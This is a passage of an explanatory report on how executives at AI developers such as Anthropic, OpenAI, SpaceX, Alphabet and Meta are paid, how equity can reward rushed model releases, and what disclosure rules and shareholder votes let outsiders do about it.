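# How outsiders can influence executive pay and incentives at AI developers

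## Why does it matter how AI developers pay the people who run them?

An AI developer is a company that trains its own most capable general-purpose AI models. Some, like OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), do little else. Others, like Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, build models alongside older businesses. Executives decide when a new model is ready for release, how long staff test it first and how much money goes to safety research. How they gain or lose from those decisions depends on their pay plan, which a group of directors called the compensation committee sets. People who have an interest in that plan but do not manage the firm, including shareholders, regulators, insurers and members of the public, are usually called outside stakeholders.

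### What a pay package contains

Salary is a fixed sum, paid however the firm performs unless it goes bankrupt. A bonus is extra cash for hitting targets, normally over one year. Technology firms pay their top executives mostly in shares, in two main forms. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once the executive has met conditions such as staying for a given time. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted, called the strike price.

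RSUs and options differ in value when the share price moves. If a share trades at 100 on the day of the award and then falls to 80, an RSU is worth 80 and an option with a strike price of 100 is worth nothing, since nobody would pay 100 for a share that costs 80. If the share rises to 150, the RSU is worth 150 and the option 50. Options pay only for growth in the share price, and their value can rise very fast. Anthropic gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, options in June 2025 with a strike price of $2.38, and a share was worth $17.66 by the end of the year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

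Awards vest, or become the executive's property, in stages. Under a common schedule, a quarter vests after one year and the rest vests monthly over the next three. Executives who leave early forfeit whatever has not vested, which encourages them to stay. The schedule also ties their wealth to the share price for those few years, but a dangerous flaw may take longer than that to surface.

### Managers and shareholders

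Boards pay executives in shares because the people who run a company often own only a small part of it, and what suits them may not suit the owners. A chief executive on a flat salary gains little if the firm doubles in value, but can still work at an easy pace or steer a contract to a friend. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs, after a 1976 model by Michael Jensen and William Meckling.

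According to *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026), young technology firms typically pay founders a lower salary than they could earn elsewhere but give them a large stake in the company, so that they work to raise its value and have less reason to shirk or take company resources for themselves. Shares also let a firm that is short of cash compete for staff with richer rivals. Anthropic is no longer short of cash, but it said that most of its executives' target pay is equity that vests over time, to retain them and to align their incentives with long-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*.

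A manager who holds enough shares will want roughly what shareholders want, which may or may not be good for everyone else.

### Shareholders and the public

A shareholder in a limited company can lose no more than she invested. If the company does damage worth ten times its own value, its shares fall to zero and the victims bear at least nine-tenths of the damage.

The clearest account of how this affects executive pay comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, much of the criticism of bankers' pay was that it rewarded short-term results even if the loans behind them later failed. *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (Bebchuk and Spamann, 2010) described a separate problem. Bank executives who own shares benefit from any gains to common shareholders, but they don't bear the losses that a failed gamble imposes on bondholders, depositors and the government that guarantees the deposits. Bebchuk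 (2009) had already pointed out that this problem would persist even if executives' payoffs exactly matched those of long-term shareholders, so longer vesting alone does not solve it.

A bank's bondholders can at least charge more interest or write restrictions into the loan, but most of the people a dangerous AI model might injure have no contract with its developer and nothing to bargain with. This makes the problem worse at an AI developer.

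As an invented example, suppose a firm is worth 100 and has a new model nearly ready. If it tests the model carefully before release, the firm will be worth 110 for certain. If it rushes, there is a 90% chance that the firm will be worth 150 and a 10% chance that the model causes a disaster that destroys the firm and does 1,000 of harm to other people. The table compares the expected value of each choice to an owner of all the shares, the holder of an option to buy them for 100, a creditor owed a fixed 50, and society (the firm's value minus the harm to others).

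| Party | Careful release | Rushed release | Rushing pays if the chance of disaster is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | 110 | 0.9 × 150 = 135 | 27% |
| Option holder (strike price 100) | 10 | 0.9 × 50 = 45 | 80% |
| Person owed a fixed 50 | 50 | 0.9 × 50 = 45 | never |
| Society | 110 | 0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 35 | 3.5% |

The shareholder gains 25 by rushing, while society loses 75. The option holder has an even stronger incentive to rush, because the disaster costs her only the 10 she would have made from the careful release. The shareholder, the option holder and the creditor all leave the 1,000 of harm out of their private calculations, so they would make the same choices if it were a million.

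Nobody knows the real odds, so the last column, which gives the chance of disaster at which each party changes its mind, is probably the more useful one. If a shareholder and the public agree on a figure between 3.5% and 27%, they will still disagree about the release.

If the manager is paid a flat salary, she is in the same position as the person owed 50 and prefers the careful release. If she is given shares to stop her coasting, she switches to the rushed one, so aligning her interests with those of shareholders has moved them away from the public's. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, similarly argues that staff and suppliers who hold equity will want more profitable but riskier choices, while salaried staff and ordinary creditors prefer stability.

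Fixed pay doesn't solve the problem by itself, though. The person owed 50 avoids the rushed release only because a disaster would bankrupt the firm and she would lose her 50. She would also refuse gambles that the public should welcome. If the chance of disaster were only 2%, rushing would be worth 127 to society and care 110, but she would still refuse to rush because she would expect to receive 49 instead of 50. Weiss gives an example where this sort of caution works against safety. An imaginary start-up is worth $100 million and has two equal owners, one of whom must give a nonprofit anything he receives above $50 million. A proposed safety feature has an even chance of raising the firm's value to $120 million or cutting it to $90 million. The uncapped owner expects to gain $2.5 million and supports it. The capped owner gains nothing in the good outcome and loses $5 million in the bad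 one, so he opposes it unless he cares enough about the public to take the loss. Reversing the order of preferences in the release example would take more specific terms, such as pay that the firm holds back for years and cancels after an accident.

The example omits any benefit to users beyond what the firm earns from them. According to an article on Lawfare, AI development has large effects on outsiders, both good and bad. If the rushed model helped doctors save lives sooner, society's 35 would be higher. The example also omits shareholders' other investments. Many shareholders own a slice of the whole market, so a disaster big enough to hurt the economy would hurt them through those holdings. An executive with most of her wealth in one firm has much less of that exposure.

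### How far real developers resemble the invented firm

Whether a developer could pay for an accident depends largely on the accident's size. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether leading developers could pay damages of about $20 billion. OpenAI probably could. It said it ended the third quarter of 2026 with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Its shareholders would lose money from an accident on that scale if a court held the company liable. But a contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that leading developers could not pay for the most serious harms they might cause, and that they underinvest in safety largely for this reason and because they are racing one another.

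A developer may also spend less on preventing small failures than would be best for the market as a whole, because its customers keep part of the benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds this in a model of a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The analysis covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, respondents assigned primary responsibility for most risks to developers and governments. The study's discussion of the results describes misaligned incentives, in which outsiders bear costs that regulation, liability or compulsory insurance could shift back to developers.

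Pay also affects the people who might restrain an executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had no duty to shareholders, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving. The staff owned equity, and a share sale the following February valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* presents this as equity holders overpowering a board with a public mission, but concedes that its account is speculative. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that people still dispute what happened, and that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns.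 Loyalty to Altman would also explain the revolt.

### The case that founders already have reason to be careful

There is a serious argument that none of this needs fixing, at least where founders are in charge. Anthropic's seven co-founders each held roughly 240 million shares before the company listed in November 2026, and each sold about 3.4 million in the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* coverage. They kept more than 98% of their holdings. *Die größten Börsengänge 2027* (2026), a German survey of stock-market listings, gives the company's market value as $1.72 trillion, which makes each stake worth tens of billions of dollars. Unlike the option holder, these founders have a lot to lose. The expected values in the table also assume indifference to risk, but few people would accept a 10% chance of losing their whole fortune to make it about a third larger, so a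 founder might well take the certain 110.

Reputation has a similar effect. Weiss observes that a safety feature can raise a firm's value by sparing it bad publicity, lawsuits and regulators' attention. Some founders also clearly care about more than money. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. Weiss adds that founders often understand the technical risks better than independent outsiders do, so a founder with a conflict of interest may still make the better decision. Different pay would not prevent a dangerous release that resulted from an honest mistake.

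Some commentators made much the same argument about bankers, as Bebchuk recounts in *How to fix bankers' pay*. They reasoned that the executives of the failed banks had presumably lost their own fortunes along with the shareholders, so they must have misread the risks or been overconfident, and a different pay plan would have made no difference.

The argument from wealth applies mainly to disasters that also ruin the firm. Suppose the disaster in the example still does 1,000 of harm to other people, but nobody can prove the cause in court and the firm survives, worth 150. Rushing now brings the founder a certain 150, which even the most cautious founder would prefer to 110. The argument also assumes that a careful release is safe for the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic as claiming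 that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI comes to improve itself, and concludes that Anthropic will mostly not slow down unless the whole industry does. A founder who believes that going slowly means losing would see a risk to their fortune whether they rushed or not.

It is harder to judge how much a company's mission matters. Mowshowitz thought that the filing played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, but a document for investors is a poor place to look for either. OpenAI's history is better evidence. Its founders chose a nonprofit partly to avoid a duty to maximise profit. They then concluded that they could not compete without far more capital and added for-profit companies, which they could have done while sincerely believing in the mission.

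### Who holds the votes

What outsiders can do about pay depends heavily on who controls the firm, and as of December 2026 developers fall into three groups.

Microsoft and Amazon are widely held. Their shares trade on a stock exchange, each share carries one vote, and no person or group owns close to half of them. Large investors who dislike a pay plan can put pressure on the directors who approved it. But these investors are in the same position as the shareholder in the example, so their pressure may well favour the rushed release.

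Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and Anthropic are also listed, but a few people dominate each of them. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, rely on dual-class shares, in which the founders' shares carry more votes than the public's. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 and owns the AI developer xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, likens Anthropic's share structure to theirs, though it is more elaborate, with five classes of common stock and only one for sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, owned by the co-founders' company, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast those votes.

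However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors, so the founders do not choose most of the board. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* explains that this power makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq rules. In a controlled company, one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, and the company may skip some of the usual rules on board independence.

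OpenAI is the largest developer that is still privately held, so its investors have whatever rights they negotiated and the public has no vote. Stokel-Walker reports that a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director. OpenAI confidentially filed draft listing papers in June 2026, and the Financial Times reported on December 1 that it now plans to list in the first half of 2027. If the foundation keeps its power over the board after the listing, OpenAI's public shareholders will probably have about as little say over executives' pay as Anthropic's have now.

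## What are AI executives paid for now, and how can outsiders find out?

SpaceX and Anthropic had to publish their executives' pay to go public in 2026, so outsiders now know much more about AI executives' pay than they did a year ago. The packages mostly reward executives for staying and for raising the company's market value, and Elon Musk can also earn shares by building a vast amount of computing power in space. According to the disclosures, none of the share awards at Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet or Meta depends on the safety of an AI model. Microsoft comes closest among the large developers by linking part of its senior executives' pay to cybersecurity.

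### Anthropic

Dario Amodei's reported pay for 2025 was $17.96 million. Financial Express took the components of this figure from the October 2026 prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public.

| Component | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salary | $654,167 |
| 1,717,000 RSUs | $9.26 million |
| 992,500 stock options at $2.38 | $4.03 million |
| Personal security | $2.75 million |
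| Gain from a share buyback in June 2025 | $1.15 million |
| Private flights, retirement contribution and a valuation report | about $112,000 |

His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, had the same salary and share awards, and her total pay was $16.41 million. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, was paid only $720,250 in total because he received no new shares that year. When he joined in 2024, he had received options on 14 million shares at $1.30 each.

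The figures for RSUs and options are estimates of their value when the board granted them, so they go out of date quickly at a company growing this fast. At $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic sold shares in November 2026, Dario Amodei's 2025 RSUs would be worth about $143 million and his options would show a gain of about $80 million. In 2026 the board gave each of the Amodeis another 2.9 million RSUs and 1.4 million options at $17.66, and each package would be worth about $335 million at the same share price. It also raised their salaries to $1.38 million.

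Amodei's 2025 options vested monthly and had all vested by the end of that year. For his RSUs to vest, he had to stay at the company and Anthropic's registration for the listing had to take effect. One-twelfth were due to vest in February 2026 and the rest quarterly, which would take until late 2028 if the instalments are equal. NDTV Profit notes that the company classes the listing as a performance condition, but it has little to do with how well anyone did their job. Private firms often add this condition because staff owe income tax when RSUs vest and can't easily sell private shares to pay it. The condition did give executives a personal reason to want a listing. Now that the listing has happened, only time served and the share price affect what these awards pay.

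Most of Anthropic's staff have similar terms, usually requiring four years' service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. If Anthropic had listed on June 30, 2026, it would have recorded $2.9 billion of cost for these awards at once and another $23.7 billion over later years. Its accounts up to then included none of this cost, because accounting rules let a company wait to record it until a listing becomes probable.

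If a model caused a disaster, the share price would presumably fall and executives would lose money along with other shareholders, but they might lose little else. The clawback policy in the prospectus lets Anthropic recover pay after it has had to correct its financial statements, and Financial Express mentions no other trigger. US listing rules require such a policy, but only for pay earned by hitting a financial target, which leaves out shares earned by staying at the company. Each of the Amodeis would get two years' salary and an extra year of vesting if the board dismissed them without cause. A ban on hedging does help outsiders, because it stops executives from quietly buying protection against a fall in the share price.

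The directors who supervise Anthropic's executives also hold shares. From 2027 each outside director will receive $325,000 of RSUs and $100,000 in cash a year, and the chair of the compensation committee will get a little more cash. Financial Express reports that Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust that elects part of the board, receives a fixed annual fee.

### The Anthropic founders' pledge

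Annual pay matters much less to the founders than the shares they already own. Dario Amodei's holding was worth about $20 billion at the listing price, around 90 times the total value of his 2025 share awards. Mint reports that five of his six co-founders had larger holdings.

The seven founders have each pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes. The pledges are worth $112 billion at the listing price, but Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders can change their minds, and they have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They also agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

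If all the founders kept the pledge, each would personally gain less from a higher share price, but their possible losses would shrink by the same proportion. In the earlier example of the rushed release, a shareholder who keeps one share in five still does better by rushing, with an expected 27 compared with 22 from taking care. She may also want the shares she gives away to be worth as much as possible, because the money will go to causes she cares about. The pledge would be more likely to change her decision if she were already torn between money and conscience, since she would have less money to gain by rushing.

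*Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that each founder will keep a say over the controlling vote after the gift, as long as they still hold at least 2% of the shares they had at the listing.

Anthropic's other charitable schemes also grow with the share price. About half of the staff take part in a donation programme, in which the company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and the board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. That is generous, but it gives employees who care about the fund's work another reason to want the company to grow.

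### Elon Musk at SpaceX

Musk's salary at SpaceX has been $54,080 a year since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX ties Musk compensation to Mars colonisation goal*. In early 2026, the board added two very large awards of restricted shares, which he forfeits unless he meets the conditions. Each share carries ten votes.

SpaceX's January award to Musk is 1 billion shares in 15 equal instalments. *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX* (Gioino, 2026) reports that each instalment requires both a higher market value, rising to $7.5 trillion for the last, and a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. Musk must still work for SpaceX when its board certifies that he has met both goals.

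The March award is more closely tied to AI. It replaced an earlier award from xAI and consists of 302.1 million shares, which vest if SpaceX completes data centres away from Earth and reaches 12 market-value targets, the highest of which is $6.6 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX's IPO Filing*. The Straits Times puts the capacity of those data centres at 100 terawatts or more, roughly 30 times the world's average electricity use. Neither award has a deadline.

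Bloomberg Government's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026) reports that the two awards would be worth about $760 billion together if he met all their targets. But Musk already had about 5 billion shares, worth some $825 billion in June. If their price tripled, he would gain $1.65 trillion, about twice as much as both awards would pay in full, so he hardly needed an award to want a higher market value. The awards are distinctive because they also depend on what he builds. Earning shares by reaching 100 terawatts gives him a reason to expand computing as fast as possible, and the reported terms contain nothing about what the models running on it should be like or how carefully his staff should test them.

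The targets may be too remote to affect anything Musk does this decade, though. Gioino suggests that the Mars award was at least partly meant to generate excitement about the listing. Musk doesn't need the extra votes either, because he will have almost complete control of the company without meeting either goal (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk bullet-proofed his $1 trillion 'Mars-shot' pay at SpaceX*). He had 85.1% of the voting power before the listing, so he can replace the directors who would certify his results.

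A November 2026 proposal to merge SpaceX with Tesla, the carmaker Musk also runs, could bring him closer to the market-value targets in his SpaceX awards without either business improving. Cyprus Mail's *Musk's SpaceX-Tesla merger proposal paves a shortcut to total corporate control* (2026) examines the proposal alongside his pay goals at both firms. A merger would immediately add Tesla's value to SpaceX's, so anyone checking the awards should find out whether SpaceX would raise the targets to match.

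### Alphabet and Meta

A single year's pay total can be misleading, as Alphabet's figures show. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, earned $10.9 million in 2025, including $8.8 million for personal security, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025*. That was less than Amodei earned, and less than the $29 million made by Alphabet's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Legal Chief's Pay Package Dipped to $29 Million in 2025* (2026). But Pichai gets his shares once every three years, and 2025 was not one of those years. US rules also require companies to report "compensation actually paid", which includes changes in the value of unvested shares. By that measure, he earned $213.9 million.

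His next three-year award came in March 2026. It includes $84 million of stock units that vest with time, the last of them in January 2029, according to Boardroom Alpha. Fortune (2026) reports that he can also earn up to $252 million of performance units, depending on how Alphabet's shareholder return compares with those of other large US companies. The award includes units in two subsidiaries, with target values of $130 million for the driverless-car firm Waymo and $45 million for the drone-delivery firm Wing. If the subsidiary units can pay out at double their targets, the total with three years' salary matches the widely reported maximum of $692 million.

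None of the award depends directly on Google's AI models, although they surely affect the share price. Because the performance units depend on a comparison with other companies, Pichai can't collect them just because the whole market has risen. Falling behind a rival could also cost him money even if Alphabet's shares went up, and the comparison includes Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. If he thinks a late model will hurt the share price, he has some reason to release it early.

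At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and gets his wealth from the shares he already owns. In March 2026 the company gave several other top executives options that would pay out in full only if its market value reached about $9 trillion, several times its value then. These options are much like the one in the release example but start much further from paying out, so an executive would lose little on them if the company's value fell by a third. The executives also hold ordinary RSUs, which would lose value in such a fall.

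### OpenAI

Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The company's nonprofit parent reported paying him $76,001 for that year. He also received no shares when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, although he has had small indirect interests through investment funds.

Altman may still have a financial interest in what OpenAI does, because he has invested in many other technology firms, some of which do business with it. Reddit's prospectus showed in early 2024 that he was one of the company's largest shareholders, and OpenAI agreed to license Reddit's content that May. OpenAI said that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and that its independent directors had approved the deal. Outsiders could make the connection only because Reddit was going public. Most of the other firms he has invested in are private.

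Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Musk's lawyers had obtained private notes from 2017 in which Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. The notes show that he was thinking about money, but they don't show what he was thinking when OpenAI changed its structure.

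OpenAI's employees own shares as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that their stock pay averaged about $1.5 million each that year, more than at any earlier technology start-up. In 2024, the news site Vox published OpenAI exit documents with an unusual condition, under which departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the threat soon afterwards. The company had found a way to cancel pay that staff had already earned, but used it to discourage criticism, which is one way outsiders might learn about a safety problem.

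### What a listed company must publish

A listed US company describes its executives' pay every spring in a proxy statement, which it sends to shareholders before the annual meeting. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) is dated April 24. A proxy statement covers the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three other highest-paid executive officers, giving three years of pay for each, the awards they still hold and what they would receive if they left. The company usually has to disclose a new award to any of them in a separate filing within four business days, so outsiders learned of Pichai's 2026 package a year before it is due to appear in his annual total. Executives must also report their own dealings in the company's shares within two business days.

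The pay table in a proxy statement covers only a few people, and at an AI developer they may not be the ones who decide when a model is ready. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which builds Alphabet's most capable models, but he does not appear in Alphabet's pay table. A company may also leave out an exact target if publishing it would help competitors. If a proxy statement mentions no safety condition, that is therefore good evidence that the top five executives' share awards have none, but fairly weak evidence about anyone else's bonus.

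These rules may change. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, held a meeting in June 2025 on whether pay disclosure had become too long and costly. In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, asked for comments on simplifying company disclosure more widely. One complaint was that companies have to count an executive's security as a perk. If the SEC dropped this requirement, Pichai's reported pay for 2025 would fall from $10.9 million to $2.1 million, but outsiders would lose little information about his incentives. Cutting the tables that show unvested awards and their conditions would do much more harm, because any condition tying pay to safety would appear there.

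### What a private company can keep to itself

Private companies do not publish proxy statements and do not have to disclose publicly what they pay anyone, so outsiders have to rely on a few partial sources.

If the company has a nonprofit parent, as OpenAI does, the nonprofit files a public tax return called Form 990, which lists the pay of directors, officers and the highest-paid employees, including pay from related organisations. This was revealing in OpenAI's early years, when the 2016 return showed that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had earned about $1.9 million. But the return often appears almost a year late, and it omits shareholdings, so it makes Altman's and Brockman's financial interests look much more alike than they are.

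Staff get some information under the SEC's Rule 701, which lets a private company pay people in shares without registering the shares for public sale. A company that issues more than $10 million of shares this way within 12 months must give the recipients its financial statements and a description of the risks. It does not have to tell them how much its executives earn, and companies usually require staff to keep the documents confidential.

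Lawsuits can reveal far more, as with Brockman's notes, but only when someone with a legal claim and a lot of money decides to sue. The public then sees what the lawyers choose to submit to the court.

The rest comes from leaks and from other companies' accounts. In *Anthropic's S-1*, published in June 2026, the broker Augment tried to reconstruct Anthropic's finances from company announcements, press reports and what big investors such as Amazon and Google had said about their stakes. Leaks about pay can be accurate but still need careful reading. In May 2025 The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* passed on a report that Anthropic was offering to buy up to $2 million of shares from each long-serving employee. Anthropic's prospectus confirmed 17 months later that the Amodeis had each gained $1.15 million from a buyback at about that time. In April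 2026 Reuters saw a confidential draft of SpaceX's filing and reported that Musk's awards were for 200 million and 60.4 million shares. The public version gave five times as many for both awards, probably because SpaceX had split each share into five in between. Reuters' figure for Rao's options at Anthropic was a tenth of the one in the public prospectus. Multiplying these early share counts by a later share price would have greatly undervalued the awards.

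When Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had filed draft listing papers, it said that it had not yet set the number of shares or the price, and it gave no information about pay. A company may keep such a draft confidential while the SEC reviews it. In July, Allocations, a firm that sells services to private investors, wrote that the founders' stakes had never been public. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reported that, as of September, no public document had disclosed the founders' voting terms.

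The founders' shares, the salaries, the strike prices, the vesting conditions, the severance terms, the clawback policy and the wording of the pledge all became public on October 26. So did smaller items, such as the $2.5 million that Anthropic paid in antitrust filing fees for each of the Amodeis. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* notes that an earlier draft, seen by Reuters, did not give the amount spent on safety research. The draft did explain that new models drive revenue and that Anthropic needs a continuous series of releases to stay competitive. Executives with billions of dollars in shares have an interest in keeping up that pace, whatever their formal pay conditions are.

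Anthropic priced its shares 23 days after the prospectus became public. Investors who disliked the pay terms could refuse to buy during that time, but demand was so strong that the company sold its shares above the price range it had first proposed. Outsiders may get a similarly brief look at OpenAI. When it lists, it will have to publish the holdings of its directors, executive officers and anyone with more than 5% of the shares, but it can wait until 15 days before its executives start pitching the offering to investors.

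## What can shareholders of listed AI developers do about pay?

Besides selling their shares, outside shareholders of a listed company can talk to the directors, vote on executives' pay, vote against the directors who set it, put their own resolutions on the ballot, and sue, in roughly increasing order of force. Most of the votes are only advisory, and founders who hold most of the voting power decide the binding ones. In 2026 the outside shareholders of Alphabet and Meta still showed that they disagreed with the founders about pay, but they showed much less interest in tying pay to safety.

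### Talks with the board

Any shareholder may write to a board, but directors mostly make time for the biggest. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) reports meetings with more than 50 shareholders, who together held about 40% of its shares. Meta listed the main subjects as governance, AI, platform integrity, young people's safety and sustainability, and did not include pay.

Many of the largest shareholders are managers of index funds, such as BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. An index fund buys every company in a market index, so if its managers dislike a company's pay plan, they can't sell the shares and the natural alternative is to talk to the board. These managers also have more reason than most investors to worry about an accident that would hurt the whole economy. But US rules discourage them from pushing too hard. An investor with more than 5% of a company can file a short disclosure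 form only if it isn't trying to influence control of the company. In February 2025 SEC staff said that an investor could lose this right by making its support for directors depend on a change to executives' pay. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they worked out what they could still say.

Boards don't have to act on what shareholders tell them in these meetings, and the public usually sees only the company's own summary. The meetings probably matter most when directors expect a close vote afterwards.

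### Say-on-pay

Say-on-pay is a shareholder vote on the pay of the few executives named in the proxy statement. Congress made it compulsory for listed companies in 2010. A company must hold the vote at least every three years, and must ask its shareholders every six years how often they want it. Microsoft and Amazon hold the vote every year, while Alphabet and Meta hold it every three years. Anyone who owns a voting share can take part, but the result is not binding. Alphabet promises that its compensation committee will consider the result.

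Funds that hold shares in thousands of companies can't study every pay plan, so many buy recommendations from proxy advisers, mainly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. ISS expects a board to respond if support for its pay plan falls below 70% in a shareholder vote, and Glass Lewis does if opposition reaches 20%. If a board ignores a poor result, the advisers may recommend voting against its directors the following year. The advisers may lose influence. President Trump ordered a review of their role in December 2025, and Glass Lewis has announced that it will stop issuing a single set of house recommendations from 2027.

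On June 5, 2026, Alphabet's shareholders approved its executives' pay with 80.75% support. Much of that support came from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and make up 6.9% of Alphabet's shares but 58.9% of its votes. Insiders hold almost all Class B shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class C shares, which Alphabet uses to pay its staff, carry none.

Alphabet does not publish vote results by share class, so outsiders have to estimate how shareholders other than Class B holders voted. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the totals in the company's June 11 filing, assumes that every Class B share voted in favour and subtracts those votes from both the yes votes and the total.

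| Votes on executives' pay (millions) | In favour | All votes, including abstentions | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| As counted | 9,989 | 12,370 | 80.75% |
| Class B (assumed) | 8,358 | 8,358 | 100% |
| Everyone else | 1,631 | 4,013 | 40.7% |

If abstentions are left out, support among everyone else is 41.1%. Either way, most outside votes went against the pay plan.

The assumption matters. Directors and executive officers own 92.2% of the Class B shares and presumably backed a plan that their board recommended, but nobody outside the company knows how the holders of the other 8% voted. If those holders had cast about 375 million of their 650 million votes against the plan, support among the Class A shares would have been 50%. It seems unlikely that so many insiders voted against the plan, but the outside majority against it is only an estimate and is fairly narrow.

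In the official result, votes against and abstentions together came to 19.25%, just low enough to stay within both advisers' usual thresholds. However, Glass Lewis's guidelines direct its analysts to look at outside shareholders' votes separately at companies whose shares carry unequal voting rights.

A no vote also doesn't record the reason for it. Four of Alphabet's executives received between $29 million and $42 million each for 2025, mostly in stock units that vest with time. Shareholders may have objected to the amounts, to the lack of conditions or to Sundar Pichai's new award, but nothing suggests that they objected to the lack of a safety condition. They will not vote on pay again until 2029, and all the time-based units in Pichai's 2026 award should have vested by that year's meeting.

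Between shareholder votes, the pay committee can change the plan as it likes. In 2022 Alphabet introduced a cash bonus that rewarded its most senior managers for progress on social and environmental goals. In February 2025 the committee ended the bonus and moved its $2 million target into performance units, without needing shareholder approval.

One shareholder vote on pay is binding. Stock exchange rules require shareholders to approve a new share plan for staff or a large increase in an old one, so shareholders could refuse to supply the shares. Alphabet asked for another 200 million Class C shares in 2026 and won 90.3% of the vote, or about 70% excluding Class B shares. Because Class C shares carry no votes, Alphabet can keep paying its staff in them without weakening the founders' control. Refusing the shares would also be a blunt way to influence a chief executive, since it would affect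 ordinary engineers' pay first. Some companies write automatic yearly increases into their plans before they list, which can postpone such a vote for up to ten years.

### Votes against the compensation committee

Shareholders who dislike a pay plan can vote against the directors who approved it. These votes have legal effect, but how much depends on the company's rules. At Alphabet, a director who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, and another board committee considers the offer. At Meta, shareholders can only vote for a candidate or withhold their votes, so an unopposed candidate needs only one vote to win.

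Outside shareholders seem more reluctant to vote against a person than against a pay plan. Robin Washington, who chairs Alphabet's compensation committee, won 94.6% of the vote, and an estimated 83% without Class B shares, on the same day that most outside votes went against the plan her committee had approved. Meta's outside shareholders were less supportive of Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee responsible for pay there. She won 86.4%, but only 56.3% without Mark Zuckerberg's votes, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*, a personal blog that recalculated the company's figures. She was in no danger of losing, because Zuckerberg's shares supplied about 69% of all the votes in the election.

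Stock exchanges also let a controlled company do without a majority of independent directors or a fully independent compensation committee, though it must still have an independent audit committee. SpaceX qualifies because Musk holds a majority of the votes. Page and Brin have a majority at Alphabet only when their votes are combined, and Nasdaq counts people as a group only if they have publicly declared that they are acting as one.

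Meta could use the exemption for its pay decisions but doesn't need it, because every member of its compensation committee is independent. Under exchange rules, that means they have no job at the company and no large financial tie to it. Zuckerberg can still replace any of them at the next annual meeting.

At Microsoft and Amazon, which have no such shares, an unhappy investor can go further and nominate rival directors. In the best-known recent example, Engine No. 1, a small fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the oil company's board in 2021 with the support of large index fund managers. It had argued that Exxon's strategy was bad for returns as well as for the climate. An investor who wanted an AI developer to change its pay plan would probably also have to argue that the existing plan was bad for returns, because the fund managers whose votes would decide the contest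 have a duty to their own clients.

### Shareholder proposals

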